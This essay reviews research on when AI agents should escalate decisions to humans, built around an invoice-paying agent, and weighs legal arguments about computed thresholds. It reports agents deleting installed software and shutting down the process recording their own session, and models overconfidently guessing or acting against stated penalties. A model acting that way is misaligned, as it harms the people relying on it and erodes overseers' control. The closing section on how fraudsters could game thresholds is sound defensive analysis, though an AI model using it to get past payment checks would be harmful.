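This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. Those alternatives included confidence thresholds, which had to be retuned for each task and cost. However, the stakes were known because the experimenters had set them, for example by making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal.

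### Several agents and one person

In the examples so far, a question costs $4 no matter how busy the clerk is. When several agents send questions to the same clerk, each question can also delay the others.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem for agents that each lack a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept. In each period an agent can search old records, work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, or send a question. It can keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person is available with probability a in each period and answers at most one question at a time. The model penalizes delays, searches, interruptions and the time taken to answer. These agents never act on a guess, so their threshold is a number of failed searches instead of a probability of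 being right.

In one example, each period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is free half the time. There is a 60% chance that the records contain the information, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. An agent with no other work should ask at once if interrupting the person costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three failed searches if it costs 8.

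An agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner, because it can work while it waits. In one example, one extra unit of work changes the best first move from searching to asking, and the person's chance of having to answer rises from 50% to 75%. A company that judged its agents by how rarely they asked would count this as a failure, even though asking first is the best choice.

When two tasks share one person, Wang and colleagues call the extra cost, compared with each task having its own person, the price of shared attention. It has a simple form when both tasks need the person's answer and neither agent has other work left. If each period of delay costs d₁ for one task and d₂ for the other, the price is

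min(d₁, d₂)/a

The person answers the more urgent question first, and the other waits 1/a periods longer on average. If the person is free half the time (a = 1/2) and delaying the two tasks costs $4 and $1 per period, the $1 task waits two extra periods, so the price is $2.

Wang and colleagues leave agents that act on a guess for later research. A rough way to include them is to add the price of shared attention to c in the basic formula. A price of $2 would raise the cost of asking about the $400 invoice from $4 to $6 and lower the threshold from 0.99 to 0.985. If nineteen other questions were waiting, and each period of delay cost $1 for every question, the price would be $38 and the threshold 0.895, even without counting the invoice's own wait. An agent that was 0.9 sure would then pay the invoice, despite its changed bank details, because the clerk was busy. The company might prefer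 to pay late, and the agents in Wang and colleagues' model would wait.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no score calculated separately for each task can always identify which question the person should answer first. In their example, task A is urgent and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records, while task B is less urgent and its agent has a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, even though A and B have not changed. A's agent will probably find the answer in the records, which leaves the person free for the third task. When agents share a person, the right command for one action can therefore depend on what the other agents are doing.

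To handle this, Wang and colleagues estimate the total cost from exact solutions for each task and each pair of tasks. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, their method's average cost was 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy, and 18% to 31% lower than those of three simple rules for when to ask. The method relies on good estimates of the person's availability. When the software underestimated availability by 0.2, the method's cost was up to 10% higher than the best policy's, and on average the method did worse than a version that ignored shared attention.

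### What is fixed beforehand and what is estimated on the spot

Before any invoice arrives, the company can choose the formula, work out what it costs to check an invoice, and decide how to calculate the loss from a wrong payment. The loss has to be estimated when an invoice arrives only if a model judges how much of the money the company could recover.

The chance that a payment is right is always an estimate, though the company can use a fixed method to turn findings into a probability. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* keeps that method separate from the costs, so when a cost changes, the company can recalculate the thresholds without retraining anything.

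| Case | Fixed beforehand | Estimated or observed on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | Formula, cost of a check, method for calculating the loss | Chance that the payment is right; the loss, if a model judges it |
| Several steps | Cost of each step, cost and reliability of the helper, threshold for each step | Chance of being right after each step |
| Choosing a question | Value of each outcome, cost of a question | The agent's beliefs, the likely replies and their effect |
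| Several agents, one person | Costs of delay, searching, interrupting and answering; the person's availability; chance that a search succeeds | Failed searches so far, work left, questions waiting, whether the person is free |

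## Whether language models escalate in the right cases

A computed threshold fits each case better than a fixed limit only if the agent has the right figures and acts on them. With the $400 invoice and its changed bank details, the agent could pay when it should escalate for three reasons. It could report a 0.995 probability of being right when the true probability is 0.9. The software could also have a wrong estimate of the harm. If it assumes that the bank would recover all but $30 of a mistaken payment, the threshold drops from 0.99 to 0.87, and an agent that is correctly 0.9 sure will pay. Finally, the agent could pay even with the right figures, because putting a threshold in a language model's instructions does not force the model to follow it.

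Each kind of mistake needs a different fix. A company can try to correct a wrong probability by comparing the agent's confidence with past outcomes, and a wrong estimate of the harm by doing its accounts more carefully. If the agent ignores its threshold, ordinary software can apply the threshold and hold the payment.

### Eight models and five kinds of decision

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested escalation on records of people's choices: whether a hotel guest kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. As a side check, they added dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, including OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

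Each model first read a case and predicted what the person had chosen. It then saw its own prediction and decided whether to act on it or escalate. Most prompts included a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Because every model got the same hint, differences in escalation mostly reflected how a model acted on a given probability rather than how confident it was beforehand.

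The researchers plotted how often each model escalated against the accuracy given in the hint and fitted a straight line. They took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold. Every model escalated less as accuracy rose, but the thresholds varied widely. The table compares them with 75%, the best threshold when a mistake is four times as bad as asking. The last column shows how bad a mistake would have to be, relative to asking, for the model's threshold to be the best one.

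| Model | Implicit threshold | Distance from 75% | Implied cost of a mistake, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | −22 points | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | −19 points | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | +6 points | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | +10 points | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | +16 points | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | +17 points | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | over +25 points | none |
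| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | over +25 points | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

These prompts did not say how bad a mistake would be, so differing from 75% is not in itself an error. A company that thought a mistake was twelve times as bad as a question would find Llama 4 Maverick's behavior about right. But it would get that weighting by accident, and switching models would give it a very different one.

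For Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini, the researchers then added a sentence saying that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, and counted how often the model made the better choice by that measure. The sentence alone barely changed Qwen's score, from 62.0% to 63.9%, and longer reasoning alone didn't help (61.9%), but the two together raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 75.8% with the sentence, 73.2% with more reasoning and 87.1% with both. Even with both, GPT-5-mini made the worse choice in about one case in eight, although the prompt contained the two numbers needed for the calculation.

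Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1. The model then made almost perfect choices, even on the film ratings, which they had left out of the training. But a line of ordinary code could do the same calculation, and an agent at work seldom gets a reliable hint. Without the hint, the share of correct choices fell to about 84% across all cost ratios, and to between 48% and 68% when a mistake cost four times as much as asking. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85% and usually too high.

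### When the stakes change

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested more directly whether models adjust to the stakes. They gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions ranging from school mathematics to the very hard expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost the number of points stated in the prompt. At a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

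The models kept answering almost every question, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, a model's choices agreed with its stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues then compared each stated confidence with the right threshold and declined on the model's behalf whenever the confidence was too low. All ten scores on the hardest questions improved. GPT-5-mini's, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The gain is how much the models had lost by not following the threshold.

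All ten scores were still below zero, so on these questions every model would have done better with the crude rule "never answer", which scores zero, than with the computed threshold. Applying the threshold could not have lost points on average if the models' confidence had been accurate, so the remaining loss came from inaccurate probabilities.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) seem to contradict this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They found that models' decisions were roughly rational given the models' own stated probabilities. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. At any given level of earnings, nearly all its choices were consistent with accepting contracts above a single cutoff in stated chance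 and declining those below it.

The two results are compatible, because a model can apply its own cutoff consistently and still fail to adjust it when the stakes change. Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes at a dollar either way and worked out each model's cutoff afterwards from its choices. A computed threshold changes with every invoice, so the test with changing penalties is closer to what the accounts department would ask of its agent. That test suggests the company should keep the comparison in ordinary software.

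### Whether confidence predicts success

Making the comparison outside the model does not correct the probability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without a hint. For example, a model that escalates 30% of loans both without a hint and with a hint of 85% accuracy is behaving as if it were 85% accurate.

By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some groups of loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some groups of comments. A company that checked only the average would miss that the model escalates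 loans it could handle and acts on comments it misjudges. Because the method infers confidence from behaviour, noise in how a model escalates also affects the estimate.

Asking a model how sure it is has a different weakness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. The models learned only afterward that they had to choose between showing the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The paper measured how well the confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

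For four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, the ratings scored only 0.51 to 0.68 on multiple-choice questions. The ratings were generally better at predicting whether a model would later commit or decline than whether its answer was correct, by up to 0.26. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern. The non-reasoning models declined more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

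If Kumaran is right, a model that reports being 95% sure is partly reporting how ready it is to act. The formula would then count the agent's readiness to pay an invoice as evidence that the invoice is genuine. The contract decisions may also have matched stated confidence because both reflect the same readiness to act, which is a less reassuring explanation. Kumaran got better scores, 0.62 to 0.80, from the probabilities that a model assigned internally to the possible answers. A company can use those probabilities only if the model's developer makes them available.

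Newer models are not reliably better at predicting whether they will succeed. Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Claude models improved as they became more capable, but GPT and Llama models did not show this trend. The contract experiment tested models ranging from older ones such as GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all of them remained overconfident even after repeated failures.

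Some models learned to be more careful. Accepting every contract, or none, would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts, and its profits stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. They rose mainly because it accepted fewer contracts, as it did not get better at telling good ones from bad ones.

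### Long tasks

An agent working through a long task could, in principle, notice that things are going badly and ask before it does any harm. Kaddour and colleagues looked for such warning signs in 100 difficult programming tasks, using GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Separate agents running on the same model as the working agent estimated its chance of success before, during and after the work.

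The models succeeded on 35%, 22% and 27% of the tasks respectively. After seeing the finished work, the estimating agents put the chance of success at 73%, 77% and 61% on average. They were poor at telling good work from bad, with AUROC scores of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. Estimates made before any work began had slightly higher AUROC scores for all three models, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so a company that sent work to a human only when the estimate was below 70% would have missed most of the failures.

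Estimates fell during the work in 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. But they fell by about the same amount whether the task later succeeded or failed, so an escalation threshold would have triggered regardless of whether the agent was going to fail.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced its overconfidence. The share of failed tasks rated 70% or higher dropped from 72% to 45%, while the cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the new prompt lowered estimates for good and bad work equally, and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates worked better. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered estimates for bad work more, which would help an agent ask about the right cases, but the sample was again too small to confirm this difference.

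Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work to estimate its chance of success after every step of 499 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Only four of the ten model configurations predicted success significantly better at the end than after their first step, and models with step-by-step reasoning did no better than the others. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked uncertainty signals through long research tasks, in which agents search for information and write up an answer. It concluded that early uncertainty cannot predict failure, partly because agents often abandon one line of search and start another.

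Some results are better. In the programming test in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, the estimate came from a statistical model fitted to the small model's word-by-word uncertainty and to whether its past programs had worked. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. The estimate is therefore most useful when the work is finished, and by then an agent that pays invoices may already have sent the money.

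*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a small model by rewarding it when its stated confidence matched the outcome. In two text-based environments, the model learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but it mostly did not learn to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A third test, on a simulated shop, was inconclusive. An invoice agent trained this way might learn that invoices from bankrupt suppliers tend to go wrong without learning to notice when it had misread a particular invoice.

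Some agents do well on long tasks without knowing when they have made a mistake, because something else catches it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that programming agents overlooked their errors in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, since they could use failing tests or error messages to see what to fix. An agent that pays invoices gets fewer such checks. The bank will report a mistyped account number, but it may not flag a transfer to a fraudster.

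### Whether the questions land on the gaps

An agent can ask the right number of questions but about the wrong things. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured this by removing or muddling information in tasks that the models could otherwise do. In one task, for example, the agent had to count "quick" pit stops in a motor-racing database, but nothing said how short a quick stop was. The 300 tasks, half in programming and half in database queries, contained 1,131 such gaps. The agents could question a simulated human, which answered questions about the gaps and replied that any others were irrelevant.

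The table gives the share of gaps that each model asked about, the share of its questions that were relevant, and how often it completed the task. The final column shows how often it succeeded when the researchers supplied all the missing information at the start.

| Task and model | Gaps asked about | Relevant questions | Tasks completed | Completed with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 5% | 86% |
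| Database: GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 17% | 86% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 35% | 89% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 39% | 91% |
| Programming: GPT-5.3-Codex | 24% | 57% | 2% | 67% |
| Programming: GPT-5.4 | 27% | 52% | 1% | 67% |
| Programming: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 48% | 5% | 85% |
| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 26% | 9% | 69% |

These were leading models in spring 2026, and their successors may do better. The researchers chose gaps that an agent could neither look up nor guess, and no task could succeed until the agent had closed all of them. Its chance of being right without asking was therefore close to zero, and it should have asked under almost any sensible threshold. Misjudging the harm of a mistake or the burden of asking can't explain the missed gaps. Either the model did not notice that it was guessing, and so overestimated its chance of being right,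 or it noticed and went ahead. Trinh and colleagues found both in the records. Some models confidently filled gaps with false assumptions, and others registered uncertainty but still made mistakes.

The agents often had to start work before they could see what was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A user who approves a plan at the start, as Anthropic's coding product allows, would miss many of these gaps.

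Training can reduce the problem. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that covered the gaps. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. But the benchmark contains only tasks with gaps, so it can't measure how often the trained model would interrupt somebody when nothing was missing.

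### Estimates of the harm

There is much less evidence about models' errors in estimating harm, because researchers usually either state how harmful a mistake would be or leave it out. The implicit thresholds suggest that models differ widely in how harmful they assume mistakes are, but nobody in these studies asked a model to estimate the loss from a particular action and then compared its answer with the real loss. That comparison would be the most relevant test for an agent that judges how much of each payment the company could recover.

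The crash dilemmas do not settle it either. The six models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested on them escalated 68% to 100% of the time, with or without the hint. This could mean that the models treated life-and-death choices as more serious, but it could equally reflect uncertainty. With the hint, their predictions matched people's choices only 61% to 70% of the time. At that accuracy, asking would have been right even if a mistake were only four times as bad as a question.

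Doing harm is also different from failing at a task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes an agent that deleted the software packages installed in its environment, and another that shut down the process recording its own session, in a task that still counted as solved. An agent could be perfectly calibrated about its chance of completing a task and give no warning of either action. The w in the formula has to include damage done along the way, and p has to be the chance of avoiding that damage.

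### Against a fixed limit or a human reviewer

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* includes the closest comparison with a fixed limit, in a simulation of a junior agent and a more reliable helper. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.15 for each handover. The simplest competing method handed over to the helper as soon as a single reading of the agent's uncertainty passed a preset level.

| Policy in the simulation | Right answers | Average cost of the work, excluding errors |
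|---|---|---|
| Junior agent alone | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Always hand over | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| Preset limit on one uncertainty reading | 91.0% | 0.114 |
| Finish first, then hand over if unsure | 95.9% | 0.140 |
| One threshold on the accumulated probability | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Best threshold for each step | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The preset limit looks weak here, but it reached 95.6% with a slightly larger budget of 0.118. Most of the benefit came from accumulating evidence about the agent's chance of being right, and a fixed threshold on that probability did almost as well as one recalculated at each step. But costs in the simulation were the same for every task, so it did not test the advantage that a computed threshold should have when a $30 invoice follows one for $30,000.

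A second run tested the effect of inaccurate probabilities by disguising some failing tasks so that their signals looked like success. Disguising 30% of the failing tasks lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also handed over fewer tasks, 37% instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

In the paper's test on programming tasks, the small model solved 62.3% on its own. Handing over 37% of the tasks to the larger model partway through raised this to 74.7%, while the two models together generated about as much text as the small one had alone. Waiting to hand over tasks until the small model had finished each answer gave a similar result but took 41% more text. No handover policy could have solved more than 83.3% of the tasks, because both models failed the rest.

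None of these studies compares the agent with a tired human reviewer. The simulated human in *HiL-Bench* never tires, and the human in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model is always right. Barkan and colleagues had no human baseline, though they cite a 2025 study by Cash and colleagues in which models were generally at least as good as people at judging their own answers to trivia and picture questions. That result does not show how models compare with a tired person doing routine work such as checking invoices.

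Data on oversight in practice suggest that people don't always direct their attention where it is most needed. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic found that some form of human oversight accompanied 87% of tool calls on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones on its public API, the service through which developers use its models. Some decline is natural because complex tasks involve many more steps, and the figures don't show how many mistakes the overseers caught. A company choosing between its clerks and a computed threshold would have to test both on its own invoices.

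## Whether a computed threshold is predictable, and to whom

A computed threshold could send the right invoices to the clerks and still cause trouble if nobody can foresee what the agent will do. Casey and Niblett claimed that micro-directives keep the benefits of rules, and predictability is one of the main ones. But "predictable" has at least four meanings, and a command can be predictable in one sense and not in another.

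### Four kinds of predictability

Notice means knowing the command at the moment of acting, as when a driver sees the speed limit on a sign. Planning requires knowing the command earlier, since a delivery firm that promises goods by nine o'clock has to know the limit when it draws up the route. Inference is the ability to work out the command for a new situation from what one already knows. Consistency means that the same facts get the same answer, no matter who applies the law or when.

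| | Rule: 55 mph | Standard: a reasonable speed | Micro-directive: a limit on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | A guess | Yes |
| Planning | Yes, until the legislature changes the limit | Roughly | A forecast only |
| Inference | Easy on expressways, no help elsewhere | Possible from the purpose and past cases, with some doubt | Possible by querying the software, hard by reasoning |
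| Consistency | High | Varies with the judge | Complete if the software never changes and always gives one output for one input |

The three forms differ most in how well a driver can infer from them what the law requires in a new situation. The 55-mph rule settles every case on an expressway but gives no guidance for a farm track. A driver who understands why the law requires a reasonable speed can apply that standard to a farm track or a flooded road, but can't be sure a court would agree.

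Even a small micro-directive program produces more answers than anyone could learn. Robinson (2017), in *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law*, imagines one that sets speed limits from the hour of the day, three kinds of weather, five kinds of road and three grades of driving record, which makes 1,080 situations. A driver whose record stays the same still faces 360 of them, and a commuter might meet a few dozen in a year. She can ask the software about the others one at a time, but to work out an answer herself she would need to see a pattern. Casey and Niblett acknowledge that algorithms often find connections that look wrong to people even when they are accurate.

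### When the command goes to an agent

In traffic law, the driver who reads the dashboard also pays the fine, so a clear command reaches the person who needs certainty. An instruction to an AI agent goes to software, which gets its threshold before any money moves but has no route to plan and faces no fine. The people who need to foresee the outcome are the manager who staffs the accounts department, the finance officer who must have the cash ready on Friday, and the supplier who plans to pay wages out of it. The agent's threshold helps them only if they can tell what the agent will do with it.

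The manager can predict more from the basic formula than it first seems. If a check costs $4 and the whole payment is at stake, the threshold is 1 − 4/w, where w is the amount of the invoice. For an invoice of $4 or less the threshold is zero or below, so the agent always pays. If the agent is never more than 0.9999 sure of anything, it will ask about every invoice above $40,000, because 1 − 4/40,000 is 0.9999. Nearly all her invoices fall between those amounts, and for these she can easily calculate the threshold but not how sure the agent will be.

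She can also forecast totals. Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a month and the agent asks the clerks about 6% of them. If the invoices are independent of one another, the clerks will get between 45 and 75 questions in about 19 months out of 20. An average month's 60 questions will take them around six hours, at six minutes each. The forecast fails when one event affects many invoices at once, such as a bank merger that makes a hundred suppliers change their account details in the same week. A supplier also can't use it to predict whether the agent will ask about her own invoice.

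The supplier is worse placed than the manager because she sees neither the threshold nor the agent's estimate. If the company publishes its $500 limit, a supplier who bills $900 knows that a clerk will look at the invoice and can allow an extra day. Under a computed threshold, she learns that the agent has asked for approval only when the money doesn't arrive. She now bears the uncertainty but doesn't receive the command, so the argument that micro-directives give good notice doesn't apply to her.

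### Robinson's objections to tailored law

Robinson's article is an early critique of algorithmic law, his name for micro-directives and similar proposals. He assumes for the sake of argument that the predictions are accurate, the lawmaker has chosen a sensible goal, and nobody can trick the software. He then considers how such law would still affect freedom and the rule of law, which for him includes certainty and equality.

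Robinson thinks the large number of tailored commands threatens certainty less than it seems to. People must spend effort learning laws that apply only to them, and they cannot learn these laws from their neighbours. But he reports replies from the law professors Ariel Porat, Lior Strahilevitz and Omri Ben-Shahar, who point out that people know a good deal about themselves. A driver who knows he is careless can expect a strict limit, but to predict a uniform standard he would need to know how careful everybody else is. Ordinary law is also hard to find. Robinson recalls a 2008 English appeal in which the judges discovered, just before giving judgment, that later regulations had replaced the ones in dispute.

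Change over time troubles Robinson more. To know next year's command, a person has to guess what data the software will receive in the meantime. Robinson expects an established model to change slowly, since each new fact counts for little against all the old ones. But even slow change matters to somebody planning ten years ahead, and a sudden event could shift the law sharply. The uncertainty is greatest when the software sorts people by their past choices, because somebody choosing today can't tell which group the choice will put her in later.

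Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, rejects the bargain entirely. He argues that a legal order that computes certainty would replace law rather than improve it, and would move discretion into "the politics of measurement". For example, someone has to decide how much a changed bank account should count against an invoice, and that decision affects every later payment. Robinson is more willing to accept computed law in some fields, such as regulation, than in others, such as criminal law.

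Computed thresholds also raise a problem of equality. Legislatures already sort people into categories, for instance by putting safety duties only on employers, and Robinson adopts the English judge Tom Bingham's test that a category should be relevant to the distinction and unobjectionable. Predictive software meets the first condition almost automatically, because it uses a category only if the category predicts something, but a predictive category can still be objectionable. Leaving race out of the data does not guarantee equal treatment, since a postcode can stand in for it. Robinson cites the news organisation ProPublica, which found that crime-prediction software in Florida wrongly marked black people as future offenders almost twice as often as white people, although the software's data did not include race.

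The best reply is that the alternative is human judges. Casey and Niblett point to a study of bail decisions in which an algorithm could have reduced crime, detention and racial disparities all at once, compared with the judges' decisions. They also think bias is probably easier to correct in software than in a person. The findings about bail and about the Florida software can both be right, since an algorithm's results depend on its data and on the goal its designers set.

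Robinson's argument from freedom begins with prediction errors. Software that is right about 99% of people still restricts the other 1% for something they would not have done. Porat and Strahilevitz answer that a uniform rule does the same, based on a cruder average. Robinson concedes this but thinks it leaves out politics. Voters would not accept harsh limits on everybody's property rights to prevent theft, and commerce could not survive them. But voters might accept the same limits on a small group that software has labelled as likely thieves. Casey and Niblett attribute such overreach to reckless lawmaking rather than the technology, while Robinson attributes it to treating rights as tools for reaching an outcome.

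He also worries that people could never leave their past behind. In his example, a law bars surgeons with low ratings from risky operations. Patients are safer on average, but the barred surgeons lose the practice that might have raised their ratings.

An invoice agent has no freedom to lose, so in the accounts department these objections concern the suppliers. The agent checks a new supplier's invoices more often than an established supplier's, so it pays the new supplier later. If the new supplier responds by raising its prices or going elsewhere, it never builds the record that would get it paid at once. The $500 rule treats old and new suppliers alike. The objection is weaker here than in law because private companies have more freedom than governments to prefer people they know. It would be stronger if most companies bought the same software, since a supplier delayed by one company would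 then be delayed by most of the others.

### Human judges and AI models on the same case

A standard is only as consistent as the people or models that apply it. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 United States federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case with realistic papers. They varied the state where the judge was supposed to be sitting, the states where the accident happened and the parties lived, and which party deserved sympathy. Each judge had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, which could determine whether damages were capped.

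Some judges were told to sit in Wyoming, whose rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others were told to sit in South Dakota, whose standard is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann note in a summary of the work that critics had predicted such standards would let judges decide in biased ways.

The published article found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did, and no sign that sympathy mattered. A 2021 draft by Klerman and Spamann had reported stronger evidence for the rule. It also reported that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap. With fewer than eight judges for each version of the case, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the rule and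 the standard.

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and a co-author later gave the choice-of-law problem to AI models. The models applied both the rule and the standard with complete consistency and no mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. The human judges had reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

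This fits an earlier experiment with a war crimes case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) found that precedent strongly affected the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had behaved the same way, but sympathy had influenced professional judges. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to act more like a human judge, and none worked.

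If models apply standards this evenly, a company could write its one-line instruction about the careful clerk and still get the consistency of a rule. The experiments don't fully support that conclusion, because each used a single case in which the legal materials pointed to an answer that the researchers could mark as correct. Under South Dakota's standard, a judge who departs from the usual answer may be using the discretion that the standard gives her, so calling the departure a mistake assumes that the standard has one right answer. A company's notion of a careful clerk has no past decisions behind it and may not have one right answer.

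Posner did not treat the result as a victory for the models. He pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. For a close call that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### Wording, repeated runs and new versions

Where the materials leave a real choice, models seem much less consistent. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 answers by five models to an old question in contract law, whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. Every model correctly calculated that breaking the contract would start to pay at about $2,001, but their advice differed widely. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only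 3.9% of the time.

Lawyers have disagreed for more than a century about whether a contract is a promise or an option to perform or pay. Rizner suggests that the models differ in the values they apply, not in their arithmetic. A threshold calculation alone therefore doesn't tell a company what a model will advise. The models in this test are from 2025, and Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software, but the gap of 96 percentage points is too large for either fact to explain.

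Wording also changed the models' answers. Telling them to act as the client's attorney made Claude Opus 4.1 recommend breaking the contract 24.4 points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.0 points less often, while GPT-5 stayed at 100%. Someone who had learned the instruction's effect on one model would have been wrong about its effect on another. Adding a clause that fixed the damages in advance raised the rate by 8.9 points on average, and Rizner compares this with experiments in which people treated such a clause as permission to break the contract. Stating the price of a mistaken payment in an agent's instructions might have a similar effect, which would be another reason to keep the price in ordinary software.

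Posner and Saran could not shift GPT-4o with prompts, but a few words shifted two of these models by more than 20 points. The most likely explanation is that legal authority settled more of the war crimes case than of the contract question. Instructions about when an agent should ask are more like the contract question.

The agent's decisions can also vary, to a lesser extent, from run to run, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The agent might ask about an invoice on Monday and pay an identical one on Tuesday. If the true chance of being right is close to the threshold, this costs the company almost nothing, but the supplier gets different treatment for the same facts and no explanation.

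Variation between runs does much more harm if the invoice is false and the sender can try again. Suppose a false invoice has a 20% chance of getting past the agent on each run. If the fraudster sends it five times and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The company can prevent this by storing the first estimate and reusing it whenever the same invoice returns. It then has to decide which invoices count as the same, since a fraudster can change the invoice number and the date.

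A new version of the model can suddenly change many decisions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found widely different implicit thresholds even within one family of models. Doing the comparison in ordinary software keeps the threshold fixed, but the new model may assign higher or lower confidence to the same invoices. Rizner recommends that parties who expect to rely on AI name a "model of record" beforehand. An accounts department could do the same with its model and prompt. Its decisions would then be consistent for as long as the developer kept that version running, but it would miss any improvements in the newer one.

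### What a known limit gives away

A dishonest supplier who knows about the $500 rule can split one invoice in two, or he can send a false one for $499 every month and collect $5,988 in a year without a person looking at any of them. Robinson sets this kind of evasion aside, arguing that an accurate model would allow for such behaviour and that small changes would not lead it to a wrong result.

The computed threshold does fit that assumption for small changes in the amount. It is 0.99198 at $499 and 0.99202 at $501, so a fraudster gains almost nothing by billing two dollars less. He has to raise the agent's confidence instead, perhaps by delivering real goods for a year to build up a good record, which takes longer and costs more than typing $499. But if he also knows the formula, he can work out how much his record lets him bill. Once the agent is 0.995 sure of him, he can bill up to $800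 without the agent asking a question.

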